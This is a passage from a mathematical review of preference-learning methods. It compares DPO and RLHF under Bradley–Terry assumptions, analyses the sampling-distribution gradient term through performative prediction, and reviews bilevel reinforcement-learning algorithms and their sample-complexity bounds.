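The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which there are good reasons to doubt. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that guesses someone's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, adding "feline" should take support only from "cat". A model that extends Bradley–Terry to three options predicts that "dog" will also fall, from one half to one third. This is because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

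DPO and RLHF can agree even when no single Bradley–Terry model describes the pooled labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for a population in which each user has their own reward function. They use the same change of variables: with r_π in place of r, the reward-modelling loss equals the DPO loss term by term, whatever labels the dataset contains. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is therefore the inner optimum for the maximum-likelihood reward, which is the policy RLHF returns at the same β. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over the responses to a prompt. It also requires that a best-fitting reward exists and is unique up to a constant. They guarantee this by assuming that every response wins at least one comparison against every other.

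One example is the cycle of majorities mentioned earlier, which arises if three equal groups of annotators rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and everyone chooses according to their ranking. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If all three pairs occur equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards, and both RLHF and DPO leave the uniform reference policy unchanged.

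If people compare only a with b and b with c, the same population produces a different result. The odds are 2 to 1 for each pair, so both methods return 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, any connected set of pairs leads to the same policy, given enough labels. Otherwise, the policy depends on which pairs are compared, although DPO and RLHF still agree if they use the same pairs.

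The answer that RLHF and DPO share may be a bad one. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which each question comes with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. If 70 per cent of people prefer GPT-4's style and pick among its three responses at random, each GPT-4 response wins about 23 per cent of the time and the GPT-3.5 response wins 30 per cent, so the fitted reward is higher for GPT-3.5. A DPO policy trained on the same choices would make the same mistake, because Z(x) cancels in any choice model that depends only on reward differences. Rafailov and colleagues work this out for rankings of several responses. When people compare only two responses at a time, the problem is milder but does not disappear. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some ways of choosing the pairs, the best attainable average utility can exceed what RLHF and DPO achieve by an arbitrarily large factor.

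### Must the best policy rank preferred responses higher?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's optimal policy gives the human-preferred response a higher probability than the other one, for every pair in the dataset. By the closed form, the log ratio of the two responses under the optimal policy π* is

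log(π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l))/β

where r* is the true reward. The condition fails if the reference favours y_l strongly enough to outweigh the reward gap.

Such failures are easy to construct. One occurs if the true rewards and β = 1 stay the same but the reference returns a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The inner optimum then returns them with probabilities 4/15, 3/15 and 8/15. People prefer a to c four times out of five, yet the best policy for their own rewards returns c twice as often as a. With β = 0.1, the reference would have to favour c over a by about a million to one before the best policy returned c more often than a. This is possible for long responses, because differences in log-probability add up over the tokens.

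But DPO returns the same policy. When the labels come from the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's loss is smallest when the probability ratio of a to c is four times the reference's 1/8, or 1/2, and the ratio of b to c is three times 1/8, or 3/8. The probabilities of a, b and c are again 4/15, 3/15 and 8/15, so the equivalence holds even though the condition of Yang and colleagues fails.

Their proof reaches the opposite conclusion because they treat the labels differently in its two halves. To show that the condition is sufficient, they argue that π* is a stationary point of the DPO loss because it reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This is true only if the labels come from that model, so that c sometimes beats a and the effects on the gap can balance. This step does not depend on which response π* ranks higher.

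The argument that the condition is necessary starts with a pair that violates it. Shifting π* slightly towards the preferred response then appears to lower the loss, but the calculation counts only comparisons that the preferred response wins. The table shows how much leaving out the other comparisons matters for a and c, under the reference policy that favours c.

| Policy's ratio of a to c | Loss if a wins 4/5 of the time | Loss if a always wins |
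|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (reference) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1/2 (inner optimum for the true rewards) | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.724 | 0.031 |

With Bradley–Terry labels, moving away from the inner optimum in either direction raises the loss, but if *a* always wins, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. This would happen under any reference, including one that satisfies the condition, so the necessity argument would also rule out the cases that the sufficiency argument is meant to establish. A clarification in the paper's appendix places DPO's optimum at an infinite log ratio, which also assumes one fixed winner for each pair.

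Fixed winners are realistic in that a dataset may contain only one label for each pair. But the loss of a reward model trained on those labels has no minimum either. For any gap d that the reward model reaches between a and c, the inner optimum has a ratio of e^d/8, and so does DPO with the same implicit gap. Fixed winners therefore pull both methods away from the policy for the true reward. Yang and colleagues find a difference because they compare DPO on fixed winners with RLHF on the true reward, which no developer has.

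They also define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that still prefer the worse response, but less strongly than the reference does, and warn that DPO can get stuck there as its gradient weakens. When the reference is bad enough to violate their condition, the RLHF optimum also lies in that space. In the example, the weight on a label that favours *a* falls from 1/2 at the reference to 1/5 at the inner optimum, and with Bradley–Terry labels this decline lets training settle at the right point.

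The paper's criticism applies to the KL penalty, which can preserve a bad ranking from the reference under either method. Its remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours policies that rank the preferred response higher. Applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it beat DPO by 3.7 percentage points on Arena-Hard and by about half a point on AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks of conversational skill. Those results suggest that a different objective may be useful, but they aren't evidence about whether DPO and RLHF share an objective.

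### What the substitution can lose

On a fixed dataset, then, exact DPO and exact RLHF agree whenever the policy class consists of the inner optima of the reward class and the comparisons determine a single best fit. Neither the truth of the Bradley–Terry model nor the quality of the reference affects this, as long as the reference rules nothing out. DPO can still fall short of a method that keeps the inner problem in the following ways:

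- The comparisons may depend on the policy. DPO's dataset does not change as the policy does, so its gradient has no sampling-distribution term. Fresh comparisons can matter even when the classes match: *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which RLHF and offline DPO do equally well and online DPO does better.
- The policy class may be too small to contain the inner optimum, in which case RLHF and DPO can settle on different approximations to it.
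- The reward class may have a simple structure that the policy class lacks, and DPO may then need more comparisons to find the same policy.
- The comparisons may never reach some of the responses that the trained policy produces. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, the guarantee for a cautious form of RLHF requires coverage of one good policy, while the guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every policy in the class.

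## The gradient term lost when the sampling distribution is held fixed

When people compare responses from the policy, changing the reward function affects the outer loss in two ways. It changes the predictions about each pair, and it changes the policy, which determines the pairs that people see. The gradient of the outer loss has one term for each effect, and DPO drops the second term. With human labels, the dropped term generally points away from the true reward, although several papers treat its omission as a defect.

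### Two terms in one gradient

Ding and colleagues use the closed-form link between rewards and policies to rewrite the program with sampled comparisons. They replace r with the implicit reward r_π and the inner optimum π_r with π, which turns the bilevel program into a single minimisation over policies. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* makes the same substitution for rankings of K responses and describes the bilevel and single-level programs as exactly equivalent.

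Let p*(y₁, y₂) be the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, and let ℓ_π(y₁, y₂) be the loss on a pair, averaged over the labels people might give it:

ℓ_π(y₁, y₂) = −p* log σ(r_π(y₁) − r_π(y₂)) − (1 − p*) log σ(r_π(y₂) − r_π(y₁))

For a single prompt, the outer loss is then

L_on(π) = Σ π(y₁) π(y₂) ℓ_π(y₁, y₂)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The policy appears both in the sampling probabilities and inside the loss, so the product rule gives two terms:

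∇L_on(π) = E[∇ℓ_π(y₁, y₂)] + E[ℓ_π(y₁, y₂) (∇log π(y₁) + ∇log π(y₂))]

The first term is the ordinary DPO gradient, averaged over pairs from the current policy. The second is the sampling-distribution term. It multiplies the loss on each pair by the score function ∇log π, which gives the direction that makes a response more likely. (As printed, the formula in Ding and colleagues' paper repeats the winner's score where the loser's belongs. The version for K responses adds up all K scores.)

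Ding and colleagues compare the second term to a policy gradient, the update that reinforcement learning uses to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Here the "reward" for producing a pair is the log-likelihood of its label. The score function averages to zero under the policy, so adding the same constant to every pair's loss leaves the term unchanged. A descent step on this term therefore raises the probability of responses whose comparisons are easier to predict than average.

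The gradient that Chakraborty and colleagues derive for PARL has the same two parts. They differentiate with respect to the reward parameters, so they also need the hypergradient, which accounts for how the optimal policy moves when the reward changes. They get it by implicit differentiation, which requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. With a KL penalty and an unrestricted policy class, the closed form gives the answer directly:

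∂ log π_r(y) / ∂r(y′) = (1[y = y′] − π_r(y′)) / β

where 1[y = y′] is 1 if the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise. The division by β means that, from any given policy, the same change in reward moves the policy more when β is small.

### Offline and online DPO

Offline DPO averages ∇ℓ_π over a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that the data distribution does not depend on the policy, so DPO needs no importance weights, which correct for samples from the wrong distribution. Adding these weights shows that offline DPO's gradient differs from the full gradient in two separate ways.

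Suppose an older policy π₀ produced the pairs and gave every response a positive probability. If a developer multiplies the loss on each pair by

π(y₁) π(y₂) / (π₀(y₁) π₀(y₂))

then its average over the old pairs equals L_on(π). Differentiating the loss while treating the weights as constants gives the ordinary term, as if the pairs had come from the current policy. Differentiating the weights as well gives the sampling-distribution term. Offline DPO has no weights at all, so it uses the old distribution and also omits the second term.

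At each step, online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and takes an ordinary DPO step. This removes the mismatch between a fixed dataset and what the model now produces, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) suggest it for that purpose in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. But the gradient still ignores how a change in the policy will affect the next batch of pairs. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a theoretical study that allows a different sampler for each of the two responses, states that it stops gradients on the sampling part.

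| Method | Source of the pairs | Sampling-distribution term | Average gradient at the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | An earlier policy | Absent | Zero |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Absent | Zero |
| Full gradient of L_on | The current policy | Present | Generally not zero |

The last column assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited labels and a policy class that contains the inner optimum.

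All three methods start with the same gradient if the fixed dataset came from the reference policy. When the policy equals the reference, every implicit reward is zero and the loss is ln 2 on every pair. The sampling-distribution term is ln 2 times an average score of zero, so it vanishes. It matters only once the policy predicts some pairs better than others.

The source of the pairs also starts to matter as training proceeds. In the three-response example, with a uniform reference and β = 1, two draws from the reference pair a with b 22 per cent of the time and b with c equally often. At the inner optimum, where a, b and c have probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, two draws pair a with b 37.5 per cent of the time and b with c 9.4 per cent. Online DPO therefore gets more labels comparing the two good responses and fewer comparing either with the bad one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling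 Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies how the sampling distribution affects individual DPO steps. It proves that, in a simplified model, standard online DPO converges even though it omits the missing term.

### Label entropy and the true reward

The loss on a pair has one part that no reward model can remove and another that measures the model's error. Let p_π(y₁, y₂) = σ(r_π(y₁) − r_π(y₂)) be the policy's prediction of p*. Then

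ℓ_π(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁, y₂) + D_π(y₁, y₂)

H is the label entropy, −p* log p* − (1 − p*) log(1 − p*). It is largest, at ln 2, when people split evenly. D_π is the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, and is zero when they agree. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity for pairs drawn from the policy being trained.

On a fixed dataset, the average label entropy is constant, so minimising the total loss is the same as minimising the divergence. When the pairs come from the policy, the average entropy changes with the policy, so the two problems differ.

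At the true reward, the divergence is zero on every pair. Zero is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. The ordinary term also vanishes there, which leaves only the policy's effect on the average label entropy, and that effect need not be zero.

The three-response example makes this concrete. At the true rewards, let m(y) be the expected loss when y is compared with a random draw from the policy, and let m̄ be the average of m(y) over the policy. The derivative of the outer loss with respect to the reward of y is

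(2/β) π_r(y) (m(y) − m̄)

A pair of identical responses has a loss of ln 2. The losses on the other pairs are the entropies of the true probabilities: 0.683 for a and b, 0.562 for b and c, and 0.500 for a and c. With β = 1, m̄ is 0.653.

| Response | Probability at the inner optimum | Expected loss m(y) | Derivative of the outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.665 | +0.012 |
| b | 0.375 | 0.672 | +0.014 |
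| c | 0.125 | 0.548 | −0.026 |

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives. It lowers the rewards of a and b and raises the reward of c, the worst response. People agree most about comparisons with c, so producing c more often makes the labels easier to predict. (Excluding identical pairs gives +0.010, +0.026 and −0.036, with the same signs.)

The push in the wrong direction from label entropy can also be stronger than the correction from ordinary DPO. Suppose the reward for c is 0.1 too high and the other two are correct. The ordinary term contributes +0.004 to the derivative for c, which would lower that reward. In the sampling-distribution term, the divergence part adds less than 0.0002, while the label-entropy part contributes −0.027, more than six times the size of the correction.

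If the errors in the reward gaps are of size δ, the ordinary term is proportional to δ, while the divergence is proportional to δ². When δ is small, the ordinary term therefore makes up almost the whole gradient of the divergence, and the sampling-distribution term consists almost entirely of the entropy effect. Omitting the sampling-distribution term then makes very little difference to online DPO.

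Starting from the true rewards, descent on the full outer loss reaches a nearby local minimum. The loss is lower if the reward of b falls without limit, as the last row of the table shows.

| Probabilities of a, b, c | Label entropy | Divergence | Outer loss | J under the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.375, 0.125 (true rewards) | 0.653 | 0 | 0.653 | 0.981 |
| 0.474, 0.341, 0.185 (nearby minimum) | 0.640 | 0.006 | 0.646 | 0.966 |
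| 0.72, 0, 0.28 (a limit, never reached) | 0.615 | 0.007 | 0.622 | 0.49 |

At the nearby minimum, the policy returns c 18.5 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent, which reduces J by only 0.015. Dropping b altogether reduces J far more.

If every pair of responses had the same label entropy, including pairs of identical responses, the entropy would not depend on the policy and this bias would disappear. Label entropy is unlikely to be this uniform, because people find some choices much harder than others.

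To account for how the pairs will change, a developer could minimise the divergence alone. Su and colleagues prove that the policy which minimises it on its own samples is the inner optimum for the true reward. This is hard to do in practice because the correction requires the label entropy of each pair, and a single label does not show how evenly people would split. Avoiding the entropy bias also does not guarantee that training will reach this optimum. A policy that almost always returns one response brings the divergence close to zero too, because nearly all its pairs are identical.

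Two losses can differ in value and still have the same minimiser. In the example, the inner optimum minimises both offline DPO with equal numbers of each pair and the divergence on the policy's own samples. Su and colleagues instead argue from the identity that DPO misses the inner optimum because it leaves out two terms. They write the divergence as the offline DPO loss plus one term for the gap between old and current samples and one for label entropy. The entropy correction matters for a method that differentiates through its own sampling, but offline DPO does not do that, and the entropy of its fixed dataset is a constant.

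### Exploration and convergence to the truth

According to Ding and colleagues, the extra term leads to efficient exploration during sampling because the log-likelihood is highest when the policy generates two responses that are as diverse as possible.

In the example, the term does raise the probability of c, which the policy otherwise rarely returns, and so makes identical pairs less common. But the likelihood is high only when the policy predicts the label confidently and correctly, so the term favours comparisons whose outcomes the policy already predicts well. A method designed to learn from labels would usually choose pairs on which more labels could change its predictions. The term can also reduce exploration. When the policy mispredicts a response's comparisons, the loss on them is high, so gradient descent makes the response rarer and leaves fewer chances to correct the error.

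They also list among their contributions a procedure that "converges to ground truth with provable guarantees", but their derivation of the gradient contains no convergence theorem. In the example, the true reward is not a stationary point of the outer loss, even though the Bradley–Terry model is true, labels are unlimited and the policy class contains the inner optimum. The claim therefore cannot hold in general for exact minimisation of that loss. The experiments neither confirm nor refute the claim, because they scale the added gradient by 0.2 or 0.3 and mix new pairs with the original dataset.

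PARL's criticism that standard RLHF learns the reward from an incorrect objective has the same difficulty. Whether a developer should anticipate the policy's response to the reward depends on what the outer objective measures. In PARL's general program, the outer objective can be any evaluation of the agent's trajectories. If it measures how good the behaviour is, accounting for the reward's effect on the policy helps the developer get better behaviour. In PARL's RLHF version, the outer objective is the likelihood of the labels, so anticipating the policy's response helps make the labels predictable.

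### Stable points and anticipated optima

Other fields have the same choice between adapting to a distribution and anticipating it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and define two solutions:

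- A performative optimum minimises the loss when the data come from D(θ), taking into account that changing θ changes the data.
- A performatively stable point minimises the loss on the distribution D(θ) that it produces, with that distribution held fixed.

In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts a coin toss whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X equals 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Under squared error, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the forecast and actual probabilities are both 75 per cent at the stable point. At the optimum, the forecast is 83 per cent but the actual probability is only 77 per cent.

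The optimum has the lower average error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin less random. Lower label entropy reduces the error in RLHF in the same way.

To apply these definitions to sampled comparisons, let θ be the policy's parameters and D(θ) the labelled pairs that the policy generates. Minimising L_on then means looking for a performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people respond strategically to a classifier, the Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum.

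Online DPO searches for a stable point instead. It is an instance of what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step on data produced by the current model, then collects new data. With unlimited labels, each step uses only the ordinary term, so training can settle only where that term is zero. If the method minimises the loss completely before collecting new pairs, it becomes what they call repeated risk minimisation.

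Perdomo and colleagues prove that full retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The three-response example is easier because, with unlimited labels, full retraining reaches the true reward in one round and stays there.

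"Performative Prediction" bounds the distance between a stable point and an optimum by 2Lε/γ, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the parameters, L is how quickly the loss can vary with the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. This bound does not transfer directly to language models, because the Bradley–Terry loss flattens as reward gaps grow and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

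Later work on performative prediction argues for looking beyond stable points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative loss, and others in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum even though the performative loss is convex. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) cautions that stable points can be poor substitutes for the optimum without a prior bound on how strongly the model affects the data.

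These criticisms matter most when the goal is to reduce prediction error for its own sake. A developer using RLHF fits a reward model to train a good policy, so a lower prediction error is useful only if it leads to better responses. In the example, the stable point is the policy that scores highest under people's true rewards, and moving from it towards a performative optimum lowers that score.

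### When the source of the comparisons changes the answer

The true reward is stable under every sampling distribution only because one reward function can fit all the pairs at once. If the Bradley–Terry model is false, or the policy class is too small, reducing the error on one pair can increase it on another. The best overall fit then depends on how often each pair is sampled, so offline and online DPO can produce different policies even with unlimited labels.

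In the population described earlier, two thirds of people prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. If the reference policy returns *a* with probability 1/2 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/4 each, and β = 1, offline DPO on equal numbers of each pair again leaves the reference policy unchanged.

Comparisons drawn from this policy include a more often than either of the other responses. Response c usually beats a, while b usually loses to it, so c gains probability and b loses some. Online DPO has a stable point at

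π = (0.478, 0.223, 0.299)

Fresh samples have changed the answer without any help from the sampling-distribution term.

At the stable point, each response's predicted win rate against other responses from the policy also equals its actual win rate. Response c wins 56 per cent of these comparisons, as the implicit rewards predict. The equal rewards from the fixed dataset predict 50 per cent, although c would also win about 56 per cent of its comparisons under the unchanged reference. Predictions for individual pairs are still wrong.

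For populations like this, Zeng, Viano and colleagues describe an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. It models the preferences directly, without assigning each response a reward, and then looks for a policy that does at least as well as any other when people compare their responses, after allowing for KL penalties. They cite a text summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against one trained with RLHF. However, the developer has to solve a game between two policies, which is harder than minimising a single loss.

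## Algorithms that keep the inner problem, and their cost

To account for the reward function's effect on the policy, a developer must estimate how changing the reward changes the inner optimum. Existing algorithms do this by differentiating the condition that defines the inner optimum, replacing the inner problem with a penalty, or using the closed form of the regularised optimum. All three approaches take the outer objective as given, so when that objective is a loss on sampled comparisons, they minimise it whether or not better policies have a lower loss.

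### Differentiating the inner optimum

Chakraborty and colleagues take the first route. Write V(ν, θ) for the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ under a reward function with parameters ν, and θ*(ν) for the best θ. Leaving out the optional regulariser, their outer objective G is the average of a score U_ν over trajectories from the best policy. Its gradient consists of an ordinary term and a sampling-distribution term:

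∇_ν G = E[∇_ν U_ν] + E[U_ν Σ_h ∇_ν log π_θ*(ν)(a_h | s_h)]

The sum runs over the steps h of a trajectory, with state s_h and action a_h. The environment's transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on the reward. What remains is the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward, which the chain rule splits in two:

∇_ν log π_θ*(ν) = ∇_ν θ*(ν) ∇_θ log π_θ*(ν)

The second factor is routine. The first is the difficult one, since no formula gives θ*(ν) for a general environment. But the inner gradient is zero at the optimum, whatever the reward:

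∇_θ V(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0

Both arguments of V change with ν, so differentiating this condition gives

∇²_νθ V + ∇_ν θ*(ν) ∇²_θ V = 0

and therefore

∇_ν θ*(ν) = −∇²_νθ V [∇²_θ V]⁻¹

This step introduces the inverse of the Hessian ∇²_θ V, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to every pair of policy parameters.

In the three-response example, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Use the KL-penalised objective J in place of V, with a uniform reference and β = 1. Let the policy return a, b and c in proportion to exp θ_a, exp θ_b and 1. At the true rewards the optimum is (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), and the Hessian and its inverse are

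H = −[1/4, −3/16; −3/16, 15/64]

H⁻¹ = −[10, 8; 8, 32/3]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The mixed derivatives with respect to the reward of a are (1/4, −3/16). Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives (1, 0), so a small rise in the reward of a raises θ_a by the same amount and leaves θ_b alone. The closed form gives the same answer without any matrix, because at β = 1 the log odds of a against c equal the difference between their rewards.

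The example also shows how the method can fail. If c has its own parameter θ_c, adding a constant to all three parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is singular and has no inverse. Neural networks with ReLU units have similar redundancies, since doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output. Without the KL penalty, there is no finite optimum to differentiate at, because θ_a grows without bound and the Hessian shrinks towards zero. Shen and colleagues object more generally that the discounted return is not concave in the policy, so the implicit gradient may not be well defined.

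The Hessian's size is the more obvious obstacle. For a policy network of about 2.6 million parameters, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* puts the Hessian at roughly 7 × 10¹² entries. At four bytes each, they would need about 27 terabytes, and the graphics card in its experiments had 11 gigabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters would have a Hessian of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. An algorithm can avoid storing the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, but then every outer step needs several of these products and the inverse is only approximate. Ding and colleagues warn that such approximations "can be arbitrarily bad".

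Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, takes K policy-gradient steps for the current reward and then one step on the reward. They prove a convergence rate of order 1/T and call it a sample complexity. Later comparisons count it as a bound on outer iterations, which does not specify how many trajectories each iteration needs.

### Penalising a suboptimal policy

A penalty method turns the program into one minimisation over the reward and the policy together, and charges for any policy that is not optimal for the reward:

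minimise F(r, π) + λ [J(π_r, r) − J(π, r)] over r and π

The bracket, which Shen and colleagues call the value penalty, is the amount by which π falls short of the inner optimum. For whole responses with a KL penalty, it equals β KL(π ‖ π_r), so it measures how far π is from π_r, the best policy for r.

Stackelberg's two firms show what the multiplier λ does. The follower's best output is (12 − q₁)/2, and any other output costs it the square of the difference. The penalised leader therefore maximises

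(12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ − λ (q₂ − (12 − q₁)/2)²

| λ | q₁ | q₂ | Follower's best response to q₁ | Leader's apparent profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 6.06 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 18.4 |
| Limit as λ grows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

As λ rises, the solution moves from the joint optimum towards the Stackelberg outputs but never quite reaches them, and the leader always expects a little more profit than it would get.

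Shen and colleagues prove that λ must be of order 1/δ to keep the follower's shortfall below δ. In the two-firm example, a smaller λ would do because the shortfall is about 9/λ². Their second penalty uses the Bellman error, which compares the policy's choice in each state with the best choice there, assuming optimal play afterwards. With this penalty, λ need only be of order 1/√δ to keep the corresponding gap below δ. The two penalties measure the same thing when a whole response counts as one action, because there is no later play. Their algorithm needs of order λ/ε outer iterations, ignoring logarithms, so a larger λ slows convergence. Before each outer step, an inner loop finds a nearly optimal policy by policy mirror descent, a form of policy gradient that limits how far each update moves the policy.

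The advantage is that this method uses only first derivatives. At the inner optimum, a small change in the policy does not affect J to first order, so the derivative of J(π_r, r) includes only the direct effect of the reward. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives this effect in closed form as the discounted sum of the reward's gradient along trajectories from the policy. An algorithm can estimate it by running the policy and differentiating the reward network.

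Gaur and colleagues set λ = 1/σ and train two policies for each reward function. One maximises J. The other, π_σ, maximises J − σF, so it gives up some reward to improve the outer objective. The gradient with respect to the reward parameters is then

∇F(r, π_σ) + [∇J(π_r, r) − ∇J(π_σ, r)]/σ

The second term replaces the inverse Hessian with a finite difference. It compares the best policy with one shifted slightly towards the leader's objective, and divides by the size of the shift.

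A simple outer objective makes the approximation easy to check. Suppose the leader's only aim in the three-response example is to make c rare, so F = π(c). The closed form gives an exact derivative of F with respect to the reward of c of (1/8)(7/8), about 0.109. The second policy returns a, b and c in proportion to 4, 3 and e^(−σ), which gives the following estimates. The last column is the standard deviation if the algorithm estimates each policy's probability of c from 10,000 responses.

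| σ | Finite-difference estimate | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.467 |

At σ = 0.01 the estimate is almost unbiased, but the noise is more than four times as large as the quantity being estimated. At σ = 1 the noise is negligible, but the estimate is a third too low. This trade-off determines how many samples the method needs. The squared bias is of order σ², and the sampling error is of order 1/(σ²B) for a batch of B samples. Keeping both below ε requires B of order 1/ε². With 1/ε outer steps, the total number of samples is of order 1/ε³.

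The guarantee assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires

½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ (f − f*)

for some μ > 0, where f* is the lowest value of f. The gradient can then be small only when f is close to its global minimum, so gradient descent cannot stall at a poor local optimum. Gaur and colleagues assume this for the inner loss and for its mixture with the outer objective. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* points out that the ordinary, unregularised return does not satisfy it under common policy parameterisations. An entropy bonus restores a version of the condition, at the price of changing the problem.

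That paper's algorithm gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. It updates the policy, reward, value estimates and bonus weight in a single loop, each at a different speed. As the weight goes to zero, the regularised optimum approaches whichever unregularised optimum has the highest entropy. If a and b tie for best and there is no KL penalty, the limit is an even split between them. The single loop also avoids the need to choose a target accuracy in advance, which nested methods use to decide how long each inner loop should run.

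The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples with a fixed bonus and 1/ε¹⁰ with a fading one. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 8 in the first case and 1,024 in the second. The fixed-bonus figure is more relevant to language models, because developers want the KL penalty for its own sake and have no reason to fade it out.

### Using the closed form

For whole responses with a KL penalty, the closed form already gave the derivative of the inner optimum with respect to each reward. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the reward parameters is

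∇_ν log π_r(y) = (∇_ν r(y) − E_π_r[∇_ν r])/β

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives of the reward, and the average can be estimated from policy samples alone. The demonstration term in AIHF, the program of Li and colleagues, has a gradient of this form. Averaged over demonstrations, the formula raises the rewards of responses people wrote and lowers those of responses the policy generates. In the example, people wrote a, b and c in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while the policy for the true rewards generates them with probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. At β = 1, the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood is the human proportions minus the policy's probabilities, (−1/4, 1/8, 1/8), which lowers the reward of a and raises the other two.

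Tasks with many steps need a longer argument. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy in each state is a Boltzmann distribution:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and V(s) is the value of the state, both including the bonus. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇_ν log π(a|s) = (∇_ν Q(s, a) − ∇_ν V(s))/τ

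The gradients of Q and V follow the same recursion as Q and V themselves, with the reward's gradient in place of the reward:

∇_ν Q(s, a) = ∇_ν r(s, a) + γ E[∇_ν V(s′)]

∇_ν V(s) = E_π[∇_ν Q(s, a)]

where γ is the discount factor and s′ the next state. An algorithm can therefore learn them by the methods it already uses to learn values. With a single action, the formula reduces to the one for whole responses.

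*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* credits Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) with using this route for finite sets of states and actions. The paper extends it to continuous spaces and neural policies in an algorithm called approximate hypergradient optimisation (AHO). A neural policy may be unable to represent the Boltzmann distribution, which makes the formula only approximate. AHO uses the approximate formula and has no σ to tune, so a batch of order 1/ε is enough and the total number of samples falls to order 1/ε². The bound also contains terms for how poorly the policy class approximates the Boltzmann policy and its gradient, and more samples do not reduce these terms.

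The AHO paper also drops PARL's assumption of a unique inner optimum. It instead requires the Hessian to be invertible at whichever optimum the algorithm reaches, so that the optimum moves smoothly with the reward. This weaker assumption allows several separate optima but still excludes the redundant parameters described above.

SAIL, the method of Ding and colleagues, minimises directly over policies, so it needs no inner loop or hypergradient and can compute the sampling-distribution term from the policy's own log-probabilities.

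### What the guarantees measure

The next table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In each row, ε bounds the squared norm of the outer objective's gradient.

| Source | Main conditions | Second derivatives | Outer iterations | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Unique inner optimum | Yes | 1/ε | No bound |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite states and actions | No | λ/ε | No bound |
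| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | No | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| Gaur and colleagues | PL condition on the inner loss and on its mixture with the outer objective | No | 1/ε | 1/ε³ |
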